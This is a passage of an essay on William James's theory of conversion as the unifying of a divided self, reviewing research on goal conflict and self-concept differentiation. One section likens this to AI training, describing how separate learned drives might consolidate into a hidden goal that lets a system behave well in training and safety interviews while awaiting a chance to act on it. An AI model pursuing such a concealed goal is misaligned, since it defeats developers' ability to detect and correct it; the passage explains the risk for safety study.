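# Conversion as the Unification of a Divided Self

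## William James's account of conversion and the question it raises

In the psychology of religion, conversion is a gradual or sudden change in which religious aims move from the edge of a person's motivation to its centre. The best-known account of how this happens comes from the American psychologist and philosopher William James (1842–1910). James held that the convert begins as a divided self, with conflicting aims, and comes to live by a single system of aims. He thought the process need not be religious, since a person could also become whole by losing a faith or deciding to get rich.

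James presented his account of conversion in the Gifford Lectures at Edinburgh in 1901 and 1902, and published it in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902). The lectures, which Lord Gifford founded in his will, deal with natural religion, meaning religion as it can be studied without appeal to revelation. James came to the subject from the sciences, having earned a medical degree, taught anatomy and physiology at Harvard, and written a standard textbook, *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). R. Scott Spurlock, in the Gifford archive's biography *William James*, records that James also suffered a suicidal depression during his medical studies and another bout in 1870–71.

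### The evidence James had

Edinburgh first approached James in 1896, according to Indiana University Press' *Introduction to William James*, and he began to collect religious experiences systematically only after that. He had planned ten lectures of description and ten of philosophy, but he explains in the *Preface* to the *Varieties* (1902) that the psychological material grew until it filled all twenty. He also says there that he chose his examples from the more extreme expressions of the religious temperament.

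James took much of his material from other people. Edwin Diller Starbuck (1866–1947) had circulated two questionnaires at Harvard in 1893, one on sudden conversion and one on gradual religious growth, as Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi recounts in the encyclopedia entry *Starbuck, E. D.* (1987). Starbuck later gave James his manuscripts. James had thought poorly of the project at first, and in his preface to Starbuck's *The Psychology of Religion* (1899, reprinted 1901) he admits that he had expected insincere answers from egotists and stock Protestant phrases from nearly everyone else. Reading the replies changed his mind about their sincerity, though he noted that their ideas were almost all Protestant, and mostly evangelical.

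James Henry Leuba (1868–1946), a Swiss-born psychologist at Clark University in Massachusetts, published the first academic study of the psychology of conversion in 1896. Beit-Hallahmi writes in a companion entry, *Leuba, James H.* (1987), that Leuba had himself converted under the influence of the Salvation Army and then become an atheist. George Albert Coe, a philosopher at Northwestern University who wrote *The Spiritual Life* (1900), contributed an analysis of seventy-seven converts and would-be converts. It addressed why some people undergo a striking transformation while others, waiting for one at a revival, feel nothing.

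The evidence therefore comes largely from Protestants and overrepresents dramatic cases. Leuba's article, *A Study in the Psychology of Religious Phenomena* (1896), used only sudden and well-marked conversions because he thought violent events reveal what slower ones leave obscure. He believed his conclusions mostly held for gradual conversions too, and he may be right, but a sample of sudden cases cannot show this.

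### The definition and the two temperaments

James's ninth lecture, *Conversion*, opens by defining conversion as a process, "gradual or sudden", by which a divided self, aware of itself as wrong, inferior and unhappy, comes to feel whole, right and happy "in consequence of its firmer hold upon religious realities". James adds that this definition stands whether or not one believes that God must act directly to cause the change.

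A few pages later, James defines conversion again, rather differently. He suggests that every person has, at a given time, some group of ideas to which he devotes himself and from which he works, and he calls this group the "habitual centre" of the person's energy. Someone is converted when religious ideas have moved from the edge of his consciousness to this centre and he habitually acts from religious aims. James does not mention unhappiness, or even division, in this second definition.

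To explain who needs such a change, James starts from a distinction between the once-born and the twice-born, which he took from the English writer Francis W. Newman. James's lectures on *The Religion of Healthy-Mindedness* portray the once-born as people who see the world as harmonious and God as kind, and who hardly think about their own failings. One was the Unitarian minister Edward Everett Hale, who recalled in reply to a Starbuck questionnaire that the novels of his youth often featured young people facing the "problem of life", and that he had had no idea what the problem was. James's supreme example was the poet Walt Whitman, whose disciple Dr Bucke never heard him complain about the weather, pain, illness or anything else.

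The twice-born cannot reach such contentment. The ordinary goods of life seem to them false as well as brief, since death cancels them all, and they can find peace only by giving up one life to enter another. Lecture VIII, *The Divided Self, and the Process of Its Unification*, traces this outlook to an "incompletely unified moral and intellectual constitution". Unlike people whose impulses agree from the outset, the twice-born have conflicting impulses to unify.

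Temperament is at best a rough guide to who converts. James himself calls the pure types ideal abstractions and expects most people to be mixtures. He seems to have been one himself. *William James: The Mystical Experimentation of a Sick Soul* (2024) reports that his biographers have concluded he fits neither type well. James also includes the case of Horace Fletcher, whom he judged to be healthy-minded by nature and who would therefore seem to have had little to mend. Yet Fletcher woke one morning convinced that anger and worry were unnecessary, and by his own account they left him at once.

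### Four claims

James's account runs together several things that can come apart. It is easier to test once they stand separately:

1. A division in the self comes before the change.
2. The change resolves the conflict.
3. One system of aims becomes the centre from which the person acts.
4. The new arrangement is stable.

James describes divided people whose lives zigzag as first one tendency and then another prevails. His classic case is Saint Augustine, who longed for chastity and kept putting it off. But James also thinks that everyone begins in "comparative chaos" and that the normal growth of character consists in putting that chaos in order. This makes it harder to test the claim that conversion unifies a divided self. If everyone is somewhat divided, finding that converts were divided beforehand wouldn't distinguish them from other people. They would have to be more divided than people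 who never converted, or more divided than they themselves had been some years earlier.

James is less definite about how the division is resolved than his confident tone suggests. In Lecture VIII, the impulses settle into "a stable system of functions in right subordination", in which the weaker ones presumably remain under control. Lecture IX describes an aim that grows strong enough to expel its rivals for good. A person could therefore still have a subdued craving after the first outcome, but not after the second.

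James uses an example from his own life to show how an aim moves from the edge to the centre. One evening when he was young, his father read aloud from a Boston newspaper the part of Lord Gifford's will that founded the lectureships. James was not then thinking of teaching philosophy, and the news was as remote from him as if it had concerned the planet Mars. Years later he stood in Edinburgh with all his energies devoted to being a Gifford lecturer. He mentions no inner conflict in the years between. A centre can evidently shift in someone who was never much divided, so a new centre is not evidence of an earlier conflict.

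James writes that the ideas which reach the centre seem to be "locked there", and that the new structure is permanent. He then had to explain why converts are known to lapse. In Lecture X he reports the only statistics he knew of, which a Miss Johnston had gathered for Starbuck from a hundred evangelical church members. Some 93 per cent of the women and 77 per cent of the men admitted to backsliding of some sort, but only six of the hundred reported a change of faith. Starbuck concluded that the convert's attitude to life stays fairly constant while the warmth of feeling comes and goes. This reading is reasonable, and it usefully refines James's claim by locating the stability in what people stand for rather than in their moods. However, the sample is biased in favour of the claim, because a survey of church members will tend to miss people whose conversions failed so completely that they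 left the church.

James did not think the value of a conversion depended entirely on how long it lasted. He argued that it matters because it shows a person the high-water mark of his own capacity, even if he later backslides. This may be true of its value to the convert, but it does not support the claim that the new arrangement lasts.

### Jouffroy and the miser

The list leaves out happiness, which James's opening definition includes, because of his own cases. In Lecture VIII, James insists that finding religion is only one way of reaching unity, and that the same process can work on "any sort of mental material". It may carry someone from religion into disbelief, or from moral scruple into licence. A new passion, such as love, patriotism, greed or revenge, may set it off. He maintains that every instance is "precisely the same psychological form of event", a firm equilibrium after a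 period of storm. He describes two such cases at length.

The first is that of the French philosopher Jouffroy, who lost his Christian faith after a long period of doubt. One December night, he paced his narrow room by moonlight and examined his beliefs. He clung to his childhood, his family and his country, but his reasoning forced him to let go of each. He wrote that by the end he knew that nothing in the depth of his mind still stood upright. In a further passage, which James quotes in a note to Lecture IX, Jouffroy adds that the change had gone on in silence well before that night. He had long since ceased to be a Christian, but would have shuddered to suspect it. Starbuck called such a loss of belief "counter-conversion".

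Jouffroy's disbelief was now settled, and he called the days that followed the saddest of his life. James had written a page or so earlier that unification, however it comes, brings a characteristic relief, but in this example, which he chose himself, it brought grief. Happiness may be common in religious conversion, but if Jouffroy went through the same general process, happiness cannot be a necessary part of it.

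The other story comes from John Foster's *Essay on Decision of Character*. A young man ran through a large inheritance in two or three years of revelry, and his companions dropped him when the money was gone. He went out meaning to kill himself and wandered to the brow of a hill that overlooked the estates he had lost. He sat there for hours, then sprang up exulting, resolved to recover them all, and began at once on a plan to do it. He saw a heap of coal on the pavement before a house and offered to shovel it in. He took a few pence for the work, asked for some food as well so that he wouldn't have to spend them, and went looking for the next job. In time he had enough to buy and resell a few cattle. He went on until he had more than recovered the property, and he died a miser worth £60,000.

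The two men do not fit the four claims equally well. Jouffroy was plainly divided beforehand, and his conflict plainly ended, but it is hard to name the system of aims that then took the centre. He describes an old life going out like a fire and a new one opening before him, "sombre and unpeopled", which sounds more like the absence of a centre than a new one. The miser's new centre is clear and stable, but his story lacks a prior division. Foster gives no hint that the man had wanted to be thrifty while he was still a spendthrift; he was ruined and desperate, which is different from being torn. The tale is also second-hand, and Foster admits that he either never heard or had forgotten how the man's life went on from its first successes. The two cases overlap, but "precisely the same" is too strong because each lacks an element that the other has.

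Because James's account is this general, his explanation cannot depend on anything peculiar to religion. Whatever moves a new aim into the centre must also be able to work in a philosopher losing his creed and in a bankrupt looking at his fields. Evidence about secular aims can therefore support or undermine his theory, and a study of people whose everyday goals conflict bears on it as directly as a study of a revival meeting does.

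A person can also become more unified without becoming better. The miser was more unified than the spendthrift, but few people would call him a better man. James's definition says the convert becomes "consciously" right and superior, which describes how the change feels from inside. In Lecture X, he judges conversions by their fruits and sets their origin aside.

A theory broad enough to include sainthood, atheism and avarice may end up including every lasting change of heart, and then it explains none of them. The four claims protect against this because each can be false of a given person, and two of them look doubtful in James's own examples.

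### Many drives and one goal

All these cases involve human minds. One can similarly ask whether many separate tendencies in an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind present-day AI systems, can turn into a single goal.

A neural network consists of a large number of simple arithmetical units, joined by connections whose strengths are numbers. An automatic procedure trains the network by giving it tasks, scoring what it does, and adjusting the numbers slightly to make better-scoring behaviour more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The networks behind AI assistants first learn to predict text and are later trained using reward, which is a score for how well the network did. The network doesn't need to want or enjoy the score, because the score has its effect through the adjustments.

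Suppose training rewards a network for writing code that passes tests and for giving conversational answers that users rate highly. The network may learn one tendency to pursue passing tests when it writes code, and another to pursue approval when it talks. Each is a heuristic drive, a learned tendency to pursue something in certain contexts because doing so earned reward there. The two drives can conflict, for instance when a user would be happier to hear that a broken program works.

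Consolidation is the hypothesised process by which one goal that applies across contexts replaces several such drives or comes to govern them. For example, the network might come to seek approval everywhere and try to pass tests only as a means to it. Theories differ on whether consolidation happens and how.

This question matters most to people who study whether an AI could come to pursue a hidden goal. Such a system would behave well in training and testing because doing so served some further end, then act on that end later, when it could get away with it. This requires a goal that applies across contexts. A drive to pass tests that is active only while the network writes code provides no motive for giving reassuring answers in a safety interview, but a goal active in every context can. Such a goal would also be harder for testers to detect. When drives are separate, a bad one tends to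 affect behaviour in the context where it operates, so developers have some chance of finding it there and training it away. If a single goal lies behind all the system's behaviour, a bad goal might produce good behaviour in every context they examine. No one would have chosen the goal, and even a developer with a full list of the drives that training had rewarded would not know which of them, if any, would come to govern the system's behaviour.

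## What a divided self is and how inner conflict is measured

### Alternation and coexistence

James uses "divided self" for two rather different conditions. One is alternation, in which whole systems of aims take turns. *Lecture IX* gives the example of a President of the United States who goes camping. Busy with a paddle, a gun and a fishing rod, he drops his official habits and worries altogether, and people who know him only as a statesman would hardly recognise him. James considers alternation the most complete form of division, because each group of aims can shut out every idea that belongs to the other. Since the President soon goes back to work, people don't call his holiday a transformation. If he never went back, he would be, for practical purposes, a permanently changed man.

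In the other condition, two or more groups of aims coexist, but one "holds the right of way" and produces the person's actions, while the rest are "only pious wishes". The President is again an example. At the height of his power, he wonders whether it is all vanity and whether he would be better off chopping wood.

A self can be completely divided without pain. The camper is presumably enjoying himself, and his two sets of aims do not interfere with each other. The daydream about chopping wood does not seem to trouble the President much either. James's definition of conversion, however, starts from a self that feels wrong and unhappy, which requires that the aims also conflict, so that satisfying one frustrates the other. Alternation and coexistence describe how rival aims are arranged in a person, but not how strongly they conflict.

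Saint Augustine (354–430) describes a conflict between two wills in Book VIII of his *Confessions*, which James quotes at length in Lecture VIII. Long indulgence had strengthened the old will, and the new one was still too weak to overcome it. Augustine was present in both, though "more myself" in the one he approved of. He compares himself to a man who knows he ought to get up but keeps sinking back into sleep, answering "presently" to every call. He was afraid that God might cure his lust too soon, since he wanted to satisfy it more than he wanted to lose it. He would tell himself to make the change now and come very close, but still not do it.

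Augustine's two wills coexisted rather than alternated, with the old will governing his conduct while the new one produced resolutions. James classifies him this way in *Lecture IX*, where he says that Augustine's longing for a purer life was "for a while" an example. Augustine's torment therefore belongs to the same class as the President's whim, and the two must differ in strength. James thought that Augustine's higher wishes lacked only the last degree of explosive force needed to break through and put down the lower ones for good.

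Henry Alline, an eighteenth-century Nova Scotian evangelist whom James quotes next, comes closer to alternation. He would promise God to stay away from parties, then hear the music, drink a glass of wine and join in, and afterwards go home and beg forgiveness for hours. But he isn't a pure case either, because in the middle of a party he would sometimes ask the fiddler to stop, as if he were tired, and go outside to cry and pray. His religious aims were evidently still present while he was acting on his other aims, so a person can show both forms in one evening.

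James also treats division as a matter of degree. His mild example is the English reformer Annie Besant, who relished opposition on the lecture platform but at a hotel would go without what she wanted rather than ring for the waiter. James regards this as an amiable weakness. People whose impulses keep wrecking their plans are more divided. His extreme example is John Bunyan, who wrote *The Pilgrim's Progress*. The words "Sell Christ for this, sell him for that" ran through Bunyan's head a hundred times together. One day, out of breath from refusing, he gave in, and he despaired over it for more than a year.

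Some division is also normal in youth. James accepts Starbuck's conclusion that adolescents in general, usually between fourteen and seventeen, go through much the same brooding, self-reproach and religious doubt as young converts, and feel much the same relief afterward. By Starbuck's figures, the converts' turmoil was more intense but lasted only about a fifth as long. A divided sixteen-year-old is therefore not especially likely to be about to convert, and comparisons of converts with other people need to allow for age.

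### Conflict between strivings

James worked from letters and autobiographies and had no way to measure how much more divided one person was than another. Emmons and King (1988) offered one in *Conflict among personal strivings*. Their method begins with strivings, the goals that a person is typically trying to accomplish in daily life. In their first two studies, 88 undergraduates listed fifteen each. Strivings range from the lofty to the mundane. In *Striving for the Sacred*, Emmons (2005) gives examples from his archive that include doing what is pleasing to God, not eating between meals, and keeping one's beagles happy and healthy.

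The strivings then go down the side of a grid and again along the top. For each pair, the person judges whether success in one striving has "a helpful, a harmful, or no effect at all" on the other. *Aiming at a Moving Target* (Gorges and Grund, 2017), a review of thirty years of research on conflicting goals, describes the usual scoring. Helpful effects are scored as positive numbers, harmful effects as negative numbers and no effect as zero, and the researcher adds up the scores. With fifteen strivings, judging every pair in both directions takes 210 judgements.

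Suppose a student has three of the strivings in Emmons's archive: to appear intelligent to others, to be herself and not do things to please others, and to meet new people through her present friends. Three strivings make six ordered pairs. On a scale from −2 (very harmful) to +2 (very helpful), she might answer like this:

| Success in | Effect on appearing intelligent | Effect on being herself | Effect on meeting people |
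|---|---|---|---|
| Appearing intelligent | | −2 | +1 |
| Being herself | −1 | | +1 |
| Meeting people | 0 | −1 | |

The two judgements about a pair can differ. Trying to look clever interferes a lot with her wish not to perform for others, but being herself makes her look only a little less clever. The six numbers add up to −2, an average of about −0.33, which indicates mild conflict overall.

Different patterns of conflict can produce the same sum. Her harmful effects come to −4 and her helpful effects to +2, for a total of −2. A student with one rating of −2 and five zeros would get the same total. Someone with −4 of harm and +4 of help would score zero, as would a person whose strivings have no effect on one another. Some researchers avoid this by asking only about harm. *The Role of Inter-Goal Conflict in Depressive Symptomatology* (Iszard, 2022) reviewed eight grid-based studies of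 depression, of which four measured only harm and four let help offset it.

The grid measures coexistence. The student considers all her strivings at one sitting and reports how they affect each other, regardless of which one is governing her behaviour that week. Her answers don't record when each striving is active, so they can't reveal alternation. They also don't show which striving she acts on, which was half of what James meant by coexistence. Augustine's grid might have looked much the same before and after his conversion if he still felt both pulls but had changed which one he acted on.

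Emmons and King partly filled this gap in a third study, which sampled undergraduates' thoughts and activities at random moments over three weeks. The students were less likely to act on strivings that conflicted with others, but spent more time thinking about them. Such strivings resemble pious wishes. A 1998 study of 80 students by King and colleagues, which Iszard discusses, complicates this finding. People with more conflict attained less of what they were striving for, with a correlation of −.27 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation). But when the researchers compared goals instead of people, the correlation was only −.05, so students were hardly less likely to attain a conflicting goal than any other. A high conflict score may therefore reflect the person who gives the ratings, or how much time and energy that person has, more than any particular pair of goals.

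The grid may miss some of the deepest conflicts because it compares only pairs of goals that people list, and people list what they are trying to do. Augustine might well have listed living chastely, but he would hardly have listed satisfying his lust, and Bunyan would certainly not have listed selling Christ. Emmons and King also asked the students how ambivalent they were about each striving on its own. This question suits Augustine better, since he both longed for chastity and dreaded it. *Goal conflict linked to psychological distress* (University of Exeter, 2018) gives a modern example in which a person is ambivalent about starting an intimate relationship because it threatens a more abstract goal of independence, though he may not be aware that this is the reason.

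The grid also counts as conflict much that James would not have called division. Gorges and Grund distinguish resource conflict, in which goals compete for time, money or energy, from inherent conflict, in which the goals themselves, or the ways of reaching them, are incompatible. Going to Jane's party conflicts with helping Tom move house only if there isn't time for both. Augustine's conflict was inherent, since more time would not have resolved it. But the usual question is only about harm between goals, so a busy parent with a job can score as high as someone whose goals are incompatible. Only five of the 35 studies in their review explicitly separated inherent conflict from competition for resources.

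How people word their goals affects how much conflict they report. Gorges and Grund describe an experiment in which Freitas and colleagues used a preliminary task to shift how abstractly people stated their goals. Those who stated them more concretely reported more conflict, though their lives had presumably not changed.

### Conflict and distress

James expected people to be unhappy while they were struggling to put their impulses in order. The results in *Conflict among personal strivings* partly support this. Students who reported more conflict also reported more negative feeling, depression and psychosomatic complaints, and had been ill and visited the health centre more often over the past year.

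The estimates for depression are imprecise. Iszard reports a correlation of .34 between conflict and depression in a sample of 40 students, so conflict accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in depression. Because the sample was so small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about .03 to .59. In another sample, of 51, conflict correlated only .19 with depression a year later. The interval for that correlation, about −.09 to .44, includes both zero and the earlier figure of .34. Emmons and King had not measured this group's initial depression, so even a strong correlation would not have shown that conflict made anyone more depressed.

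Iszard's review covers ten studies with 1,437 participants, and eight of them found a small to medium association between conflict and depressive symptoms. The correlation was .18 in a British sample of 224 students and other adults, .21 among 227 American adults, and a non-significant .10 among King and colleagues' 80 students. The highest, .43, came from a German study that put depressed patients and healthy people into one sample of 77. Combining such different groups tends to enlarge a correlation. Iszard also reports that a 2017 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) by Gray, Ozer and Rosenthal found that people with more conflict had more depression and negative feeling and functioned less well.

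These findings don't show whether goal conflict or depression comes first. Depression may make people see their goals, like everything else, more pessimistically. Moberly and Dickson (2018), in *Goal conflict, ambivalence and psychological distress*, offer a good argument against this explanation. If depressed people simply rated everything more pessimistically, they should also have said that their goals helped each other less, but among 210 students they did not.

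But the same study found no sign that conflict makes depression worse. Conflict was associated with depressive symptoms at the start (a standardised coefficient of .20) but did not predict how they changed over the following month (−.05). Boudreaux and Ozer, who followed 180 students, did find that conflict predicted later symptoms after they adjusted for earlier ones, with a coefficient of .15 and a p-value of exactly .05. Iszard concludes that the longitudinal studies do not support a causal link. This slightly understates Boudreaux and Ozer's result, although a p-value right at the conventional threshold is weak evidence. A month may also be too short to detect a slow effect of conflict.

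Kelly, Mansell and Wood (2011), in *Goal conflict and ambivalence interact to predict depression*, found the most depressive symptoms among students who were highly ambivalent about their goals but reported little conflict between them. Moberly and Dickson did not find the same pattern in their larger sample. If the pattern is real, one explanation is that ambivalence is worst when no competing goal accounts for it, because it then comes from a deeper conflict that the person can't identify. This would fit James's view that much of a person's inner life goes on outside awareness.

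Studies since 2020 make the link with distress look weaker still. Iszard also asked 218 students about conflict between their strivings and their values, which is close to Augustine's trouble, and found no significant association with depressive symptoms. On average, the students said that their strivings and values were in harmony. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Does Goal Conflict Necessarily Undermine Wellbeing?*, surveyed 846 Chinese students and found that goal conflict was almost unrelated to life satisfaction (−.07) but was associated with mixed emotions (.38). They argue that conflict lowers satisfaction only through mixed emotions, but they measured everything at one time, which cannot establish that order. The measures also overlap, because agreeing that your goals hurt each other comes close to saying that your feelings are mixed.

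People who report more inner conflict tend to be somewhat more distressed, but nobody has shown that the conflict causes the distress. Because this link is weak, researchers can't use a convert's happiness to tell whether he has become less divided, and have to measure the conflict separately.

### One person in several roles

Measuring alternation requires comparing a person in one setting with the same person in another. In *The Divided Self*, Donahue, Robins and colleagues (1993) measured what they called self-concept differentiation, the extent to which people see their personality as changing from one social role to the next.

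In *Individual Differences in Within-Person Variability of Personality* (Baird, 2003), participants rated how well each of 60 attributes, such as "assertive", described them as a student, a friend, a romantic partner, a son or daughter, and a worker. This gives each person a grid with 60 rows and five columns. If the attributes that fit someone best as a friend also fit her best at work, those two columns correlate highly. A principal components analysis then finds the single pattern that explains the most variance across the five columns. The differentiation score is the share of variance that this pattern leaves unexplained.

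If every pair of the five roles has the same correlation, r, the common pattern accounts for (1 + 4r)/5 of the variance, and the score is the remainder, 4(1 − r)/5. The score is 0 when the five self-descriptions match (r = 1), 24 per cent when r = .7, and 80 per cent when they are unrelated (r = 0). The score can't exceed 80 per cent in this case, because one pattern can always account for at least a fifth of the variance.

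Annie Besant, combative on the platform and timid with her servants, would probably score high. So would the President, if "camper" were one of the roles. The score therefore captures alternation to some extent, but it measures differences in traits, whereas James was writing about aims. A doctor who is brisk in the operating theatre and gentle at the bedside may show different traits while pursuing the same aim, the good of the patient. The score barely measures coexistence. Augustine could have been equally torn as a son, a friend and a teacher, described himself identically in each role, and scored zero. It would also be hard to detect someone like Alline, who moved back and forth between two aims among the same people. Researchers would have to record repeatedly which aim he was acting on.

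People with high differentiation scores seem to fare worse. Jack Block used a similar method in 1961, expecting that both very changeable and very rigid people would be badly adjusted, but he found this only for the changeable ones. Donahue and colleagues found that differentiation went with poorer adjustment in a sample of college students and another of middle-aged women. Bleidorn and Ködding (2013), in *The divided self and psychological (mal) adjustment*, then pooled 54 samples from more than fifty years of research to test whether differentiation is a useful kind of specialisation or a sign of fragmentation. The overall result favoured fragmentation, and the link with poorer adjustment was stronger in more individualistic cultures. In Korea, according to a 2002 study by Suh that Baird cites, differentiation was higher than in the West and was not associated with well-being.

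Baird himself objects that the differentiation score measures the wrong thing, at least partly. He imagines two people who are equally consistent, each changing by no more than one point on any trait from role to role. One has strongly pronounced traits and, in one role, rates herself 5 for talkative and 1 for organised. The other rates himself 4 and 2. Yet her score would be about 6 and his about 30.

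The correlation between two roles depends on how much a person's traits differ from one another, as well as on how much they change between roles. If T is the variance among the traits and W is the variance that comes from changing roles, the correlation is roughly T/(T + W). For the same W, a person whose T is nine times W has a correlation of .9 and a five-role score of 8 per cent, while a person whose T equals W has a correlation of .5 and a score of 40 per cent. People whose traits differ widely, or who favour the ends of a rating scale, will therefore appear more unified. A habit of choosing answers near the middle would have the opposite effect, and might account for some of the high Korean scores. Since traits such as neuroticism are themselves related to well-being, differentiation could correlate with distress even if inconsistency did no harm.

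Researchers can also measure directly how much each rating varies across the roles. Donahue and colleagues considered this, but reported only the other score in detail because the two were strongly correlated. The direct measure also has a flaw, because a person who averages the top mark for trustfulness must have given the top mark in every role, so only people nearer the middle can vary. To correct for this, Baird (2006), in *On the Measurement of Intraindividual Personality Variability*, removed the part of the variation that a person's average rating predicts. He also describes a study he published with Le and Lucas that year, in which variability across roles predicted how much people's behaviour changed from moment to moment in daily life. Neither kind of variability was correlated with well-being.

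Even the corrected measure partly reflects how people fill in questionnaires. Baird asked 149 students to rate themselves in four roles, then to rate four characters from *The Simpsons* and say how satisfied they were with 25 neutral objects. Students whose self-ratings varied most across roles also tended to give more varied ratings to the characters and the objects.

The scores did predict changes in behaviour, so these objections do not show that differentiation is imaginary, but they do weaken the claim that it is harmful. Pooling 54 samples reduces chance error but not any bias the samples share, and several of the best-known studies used the same standard scoring method.

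Feeling divided may matter more than behaving differently from role to role. Bigler, Neimeyer and Brown (2001), in *The Divided Self Revisited*, compared differentiation with self-concept clarity, or how definite and consistent people's beliefs about themselves are. Among 133 students, clarity explained 9 to 33 per cent of the variance in measures of adjustment beyond what differentiation explained, and it was again the better predictor among 31 psychiatric inpatients. Sheldon, Ryan and colleagues (1997) found that students' traits varied from role to role along with how authentic they felt in each. These findings fit James's definition, in which the divided self is "consciously" wrong and unhappy. The support is weaker than it looks, because the clarity questionnaire includes statements such as "I have a clear sense of who I am", which a depressed person may reject for reasons that have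 little to do with conflicting aims.

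## How a new centre of motivation takes over

James tried to explain how a person's inner division ends, which a questionnaire measuring that division can't do. He spread his account over several lectures and never laid it out in order, but it describes a sequence. An old arrangement of motives weakens while a new one develops, until something shifts the balance between them and the mind settles around the new centre.

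### Heat and habit

In *Lecture IX*, James describes a mind as a system of ideas, each of which arouses some excitement and tends either to set off action or to hold it back. In his lectures on saintliness, *Lectures 11, 12, and 13*, he calls these opposing tendencies impulses and inhibitions, and remarks that people rarely notice how constantly the inhibitions work. His listeners, for example, were sitting more stiffly than they would have alone, without realizing it. Strong excitement overrides these inhibitions. James once saw a dandy come out into the street with shaving lather on his face because a house across the way was on fire.

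James calls the part of the mind where desire and decision start at any given moment "hot". The cold parts leave the person indifferent. In a divided person, the heat moves rapidly from one part to another. When it settles permanently in one group of ideas, that group becomes the person's habitual centre.

Heat explains less than it seems to, because the only sign that an aim is hot is that the person feels its pull and acts on it. To say that a man lives by religious aims because they have grown hot is therefore nearly a tautology. James knew this. He tried translating heat into "motor efficacy", an idea's power to produce action, but dismissed the translation as circumlocution because it left open where the sudden efficacy came from. He conceded that neither the convert nor an observer can fully explain why a particular experience moves the centre of motivation, or why it often takes so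 long to do so. In the saintliness lectures he likewise admits that he cannot fully explain why a feeling takes control of one person and not another.

James compares the change to the collapse of a building rather than giving a cause. Experience adds some ideas and removes others, and instincts change with age, so the supports of an old way of life may weaken while the person continues it out of "dead habit". Then a new perception or an emotional shock brings the structure down, and it settles into a more stable position. Established habits slow the process, and new information speeds it up.

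James's comparison to a weakened building does at least explain how a small occasion can produce a large change. An Oxford graduate in *Lecture X* had spent years alternating between drinking bouts and violent remorse. One July afternoon in 1886, he took a book up to his bedroom because a young lady wanted his opinion of it as literature. In it he came upon a Bible verse he had read scores of times before, and he converted on the spot. He insisted that he had not been at all troubled about his soul that day. If James's comparison is right, the years of remorse had already done most of the damage, and the verse only completed the collapse. But a drinker who felt the same remorse and never converted would fit the comparison equally well, because we could say that his building had not fallen yet.

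### Incubation and the subconscious

James thought much of this preparation goes on outside awareness, and called it incubation. Jouffroy, who had stopped being a Christian long before he could admit it to himself, is one example. Alphonse Ratisbonne, a freethinking French Jew, is a stranger one. In 1842 he stepped into a church in Rome while a friend did an errand there, saw a vision of the Virgin, and became a Catholic. For days he had been joking about religion with this friend, who was trying to convert him. But he had also agreed to wear a religious medal and read a short prayer. He couldn't get the prayer's words out of his head, and the night before his vision he had a nightmare about a black cross.

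If Ratisbonne had not converted in the church, nobody would have thought the medal or the nightmare significant. After a conversion, it is easy to look back and find signs of incubation. James needed evidence of incubation that did not depend on the conversion, and he believed that psychology had supplied some. He told his audience that the most important advance in psychology since he had taken up the subject was the discovery, in 1886, that some people have thoughts, memories and feelings that are conscious in some sense but lie wholly outside their ordinary consciousness.

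He did not name the discoverer. Most scholars have taken him to mean Frederic Myers, a founder of the British Society for Psychical Research. Taves (2003), a historian of religion, argues in *Religious Experience and the Divisible Self* that he meant the French psychologist Pierre Janet, and she has the better case, since James elsewhere credits Janet and others with this very finding. Janet worked with a patient whom he called Léonie. Under hypnosis she could write messages, and Janet used suggestion to prolong the writing into her waking state. He could then exchange messages with the hypnotic self while the waking Léonie held an ordinary conversation. Earlier hypnotists had described personalities that took turns, but Janet's two were active at once and ignorant of each other. (Augustine knew both his wills only too well.)

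Janet regarded such splitting as a symptom of hysteria. Myers disagreed, partly because his colleague Edmund Gurney had obtained similar but milder results with healthy people, using the writing board that spiritualists used to spell out messages. Myers proposed that everyone's ordinary self is a selection from a larger stock of thoughts and feelings, and that it predominates only because it copes best with everyday life. He called the rest "subliminal", meaning below the threshold of ordinary consciousness. When something subliminal breaks through as a voice, a vision or a sudden impulse, it seems to come from outside.

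James drew on Janet's experimental evidence and Myers's theory that healthy minds divide too. Together, these let him explain why converts feel seized by an external power without deciding whether they have been. He suggested that if God does act on people, it may be through the subliminal "door". He also concluded that sudden converts differ from gradual ones in having a large subliminal region where mental work can go on unnoticed, and that a person without one can convert only gradually.

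James's evidence does not show that a new centre of motivation can develop outside awareness. His simplest example is post-hypnotic suggestion, in which a hypnotist tells a subject to perform some act after waking. The subject performs it on cue, has no memory of the order, and makes up a reason if the act is an odd one. An instruction can evidently remain outside awareness and take effect later, but it was complete when the hypnotist gave it and does not change. A convert's new centre is supposed to grow from scattered impressions into an organised system of aims, and no hypnotist had demonstrated that kind of growth. James filled the gap by assuming that the basic mechanisms of the mind are much the same in everyone, and acknowledged that a vast amount of verification remained to be done.

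The idea has had a mixed reception since then. James himself introduced the word "dissociation" into English in 1890, for the splitting off of part of the mind, and it is still in use. According to Taves, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis was by 2003 moving only haltingly towards Myers's view that dissociation need not be a disease. She finds Myers's picture of a self that can split and recombine promising, especially if one places full-blown secondary personalities on a continuum with the ordinary experience of having several roles and voices. But she also warns that the argument can become circular if a scholar defines religious experience to include only the cases that the theory explains. James's preference for dramatic converts invites this objection, because a theory of subliminal invasion suits people who hear voices and feel another will take over, but not someone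 who drifted into a faith over ten years.

Coe's study of seventy-seven people, which James reports in *Lecture X*, came closest to an independent test. Coe called a transformation "striking" if the convert felt it was distinctly different from growth, however rapid. He hypnotised his subjects and asked about hallucinations on the edge of sleep, odd impulses, and religious dreams around the time of conversion. These experiences were much more common among people with striking conversions, most of whom were also passively suggestible. Those who had hoped for a striking experience and been disappointed were nearly all of another type, who readily produced their own suggestions. Coe inferred that they had in effect persuaded themselves that nothing would happen. He concluded that one could "safely predict" a sudden conversion if an emotional, passively suggestible person prone to such automatic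 experiences was exposed to a converting influence. James thought the results justified this conclusion on the whole.

"Safely" is too strong a word for a sample of seventy-seven people. If Coe had divided them equally into three groups, each would have had about 26 people. In a group that size, a figure of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way. Two groups would have to differ by about 27 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Coe may well have found a difference that large, but James gives no percentages, though he admits that the numbers are small.

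The finding is also ambiguous. A suggestible person may convert suddenly because a new centre of motivation has been developing in a large subconscious, or because a preacher has told him to expect a sudden conversion and he tends to experience what he expects. Coe's own remarks about the disappointed candidates favour the second explanation, which doesn't require any subconscious incubation.

### Why trying harder can fail

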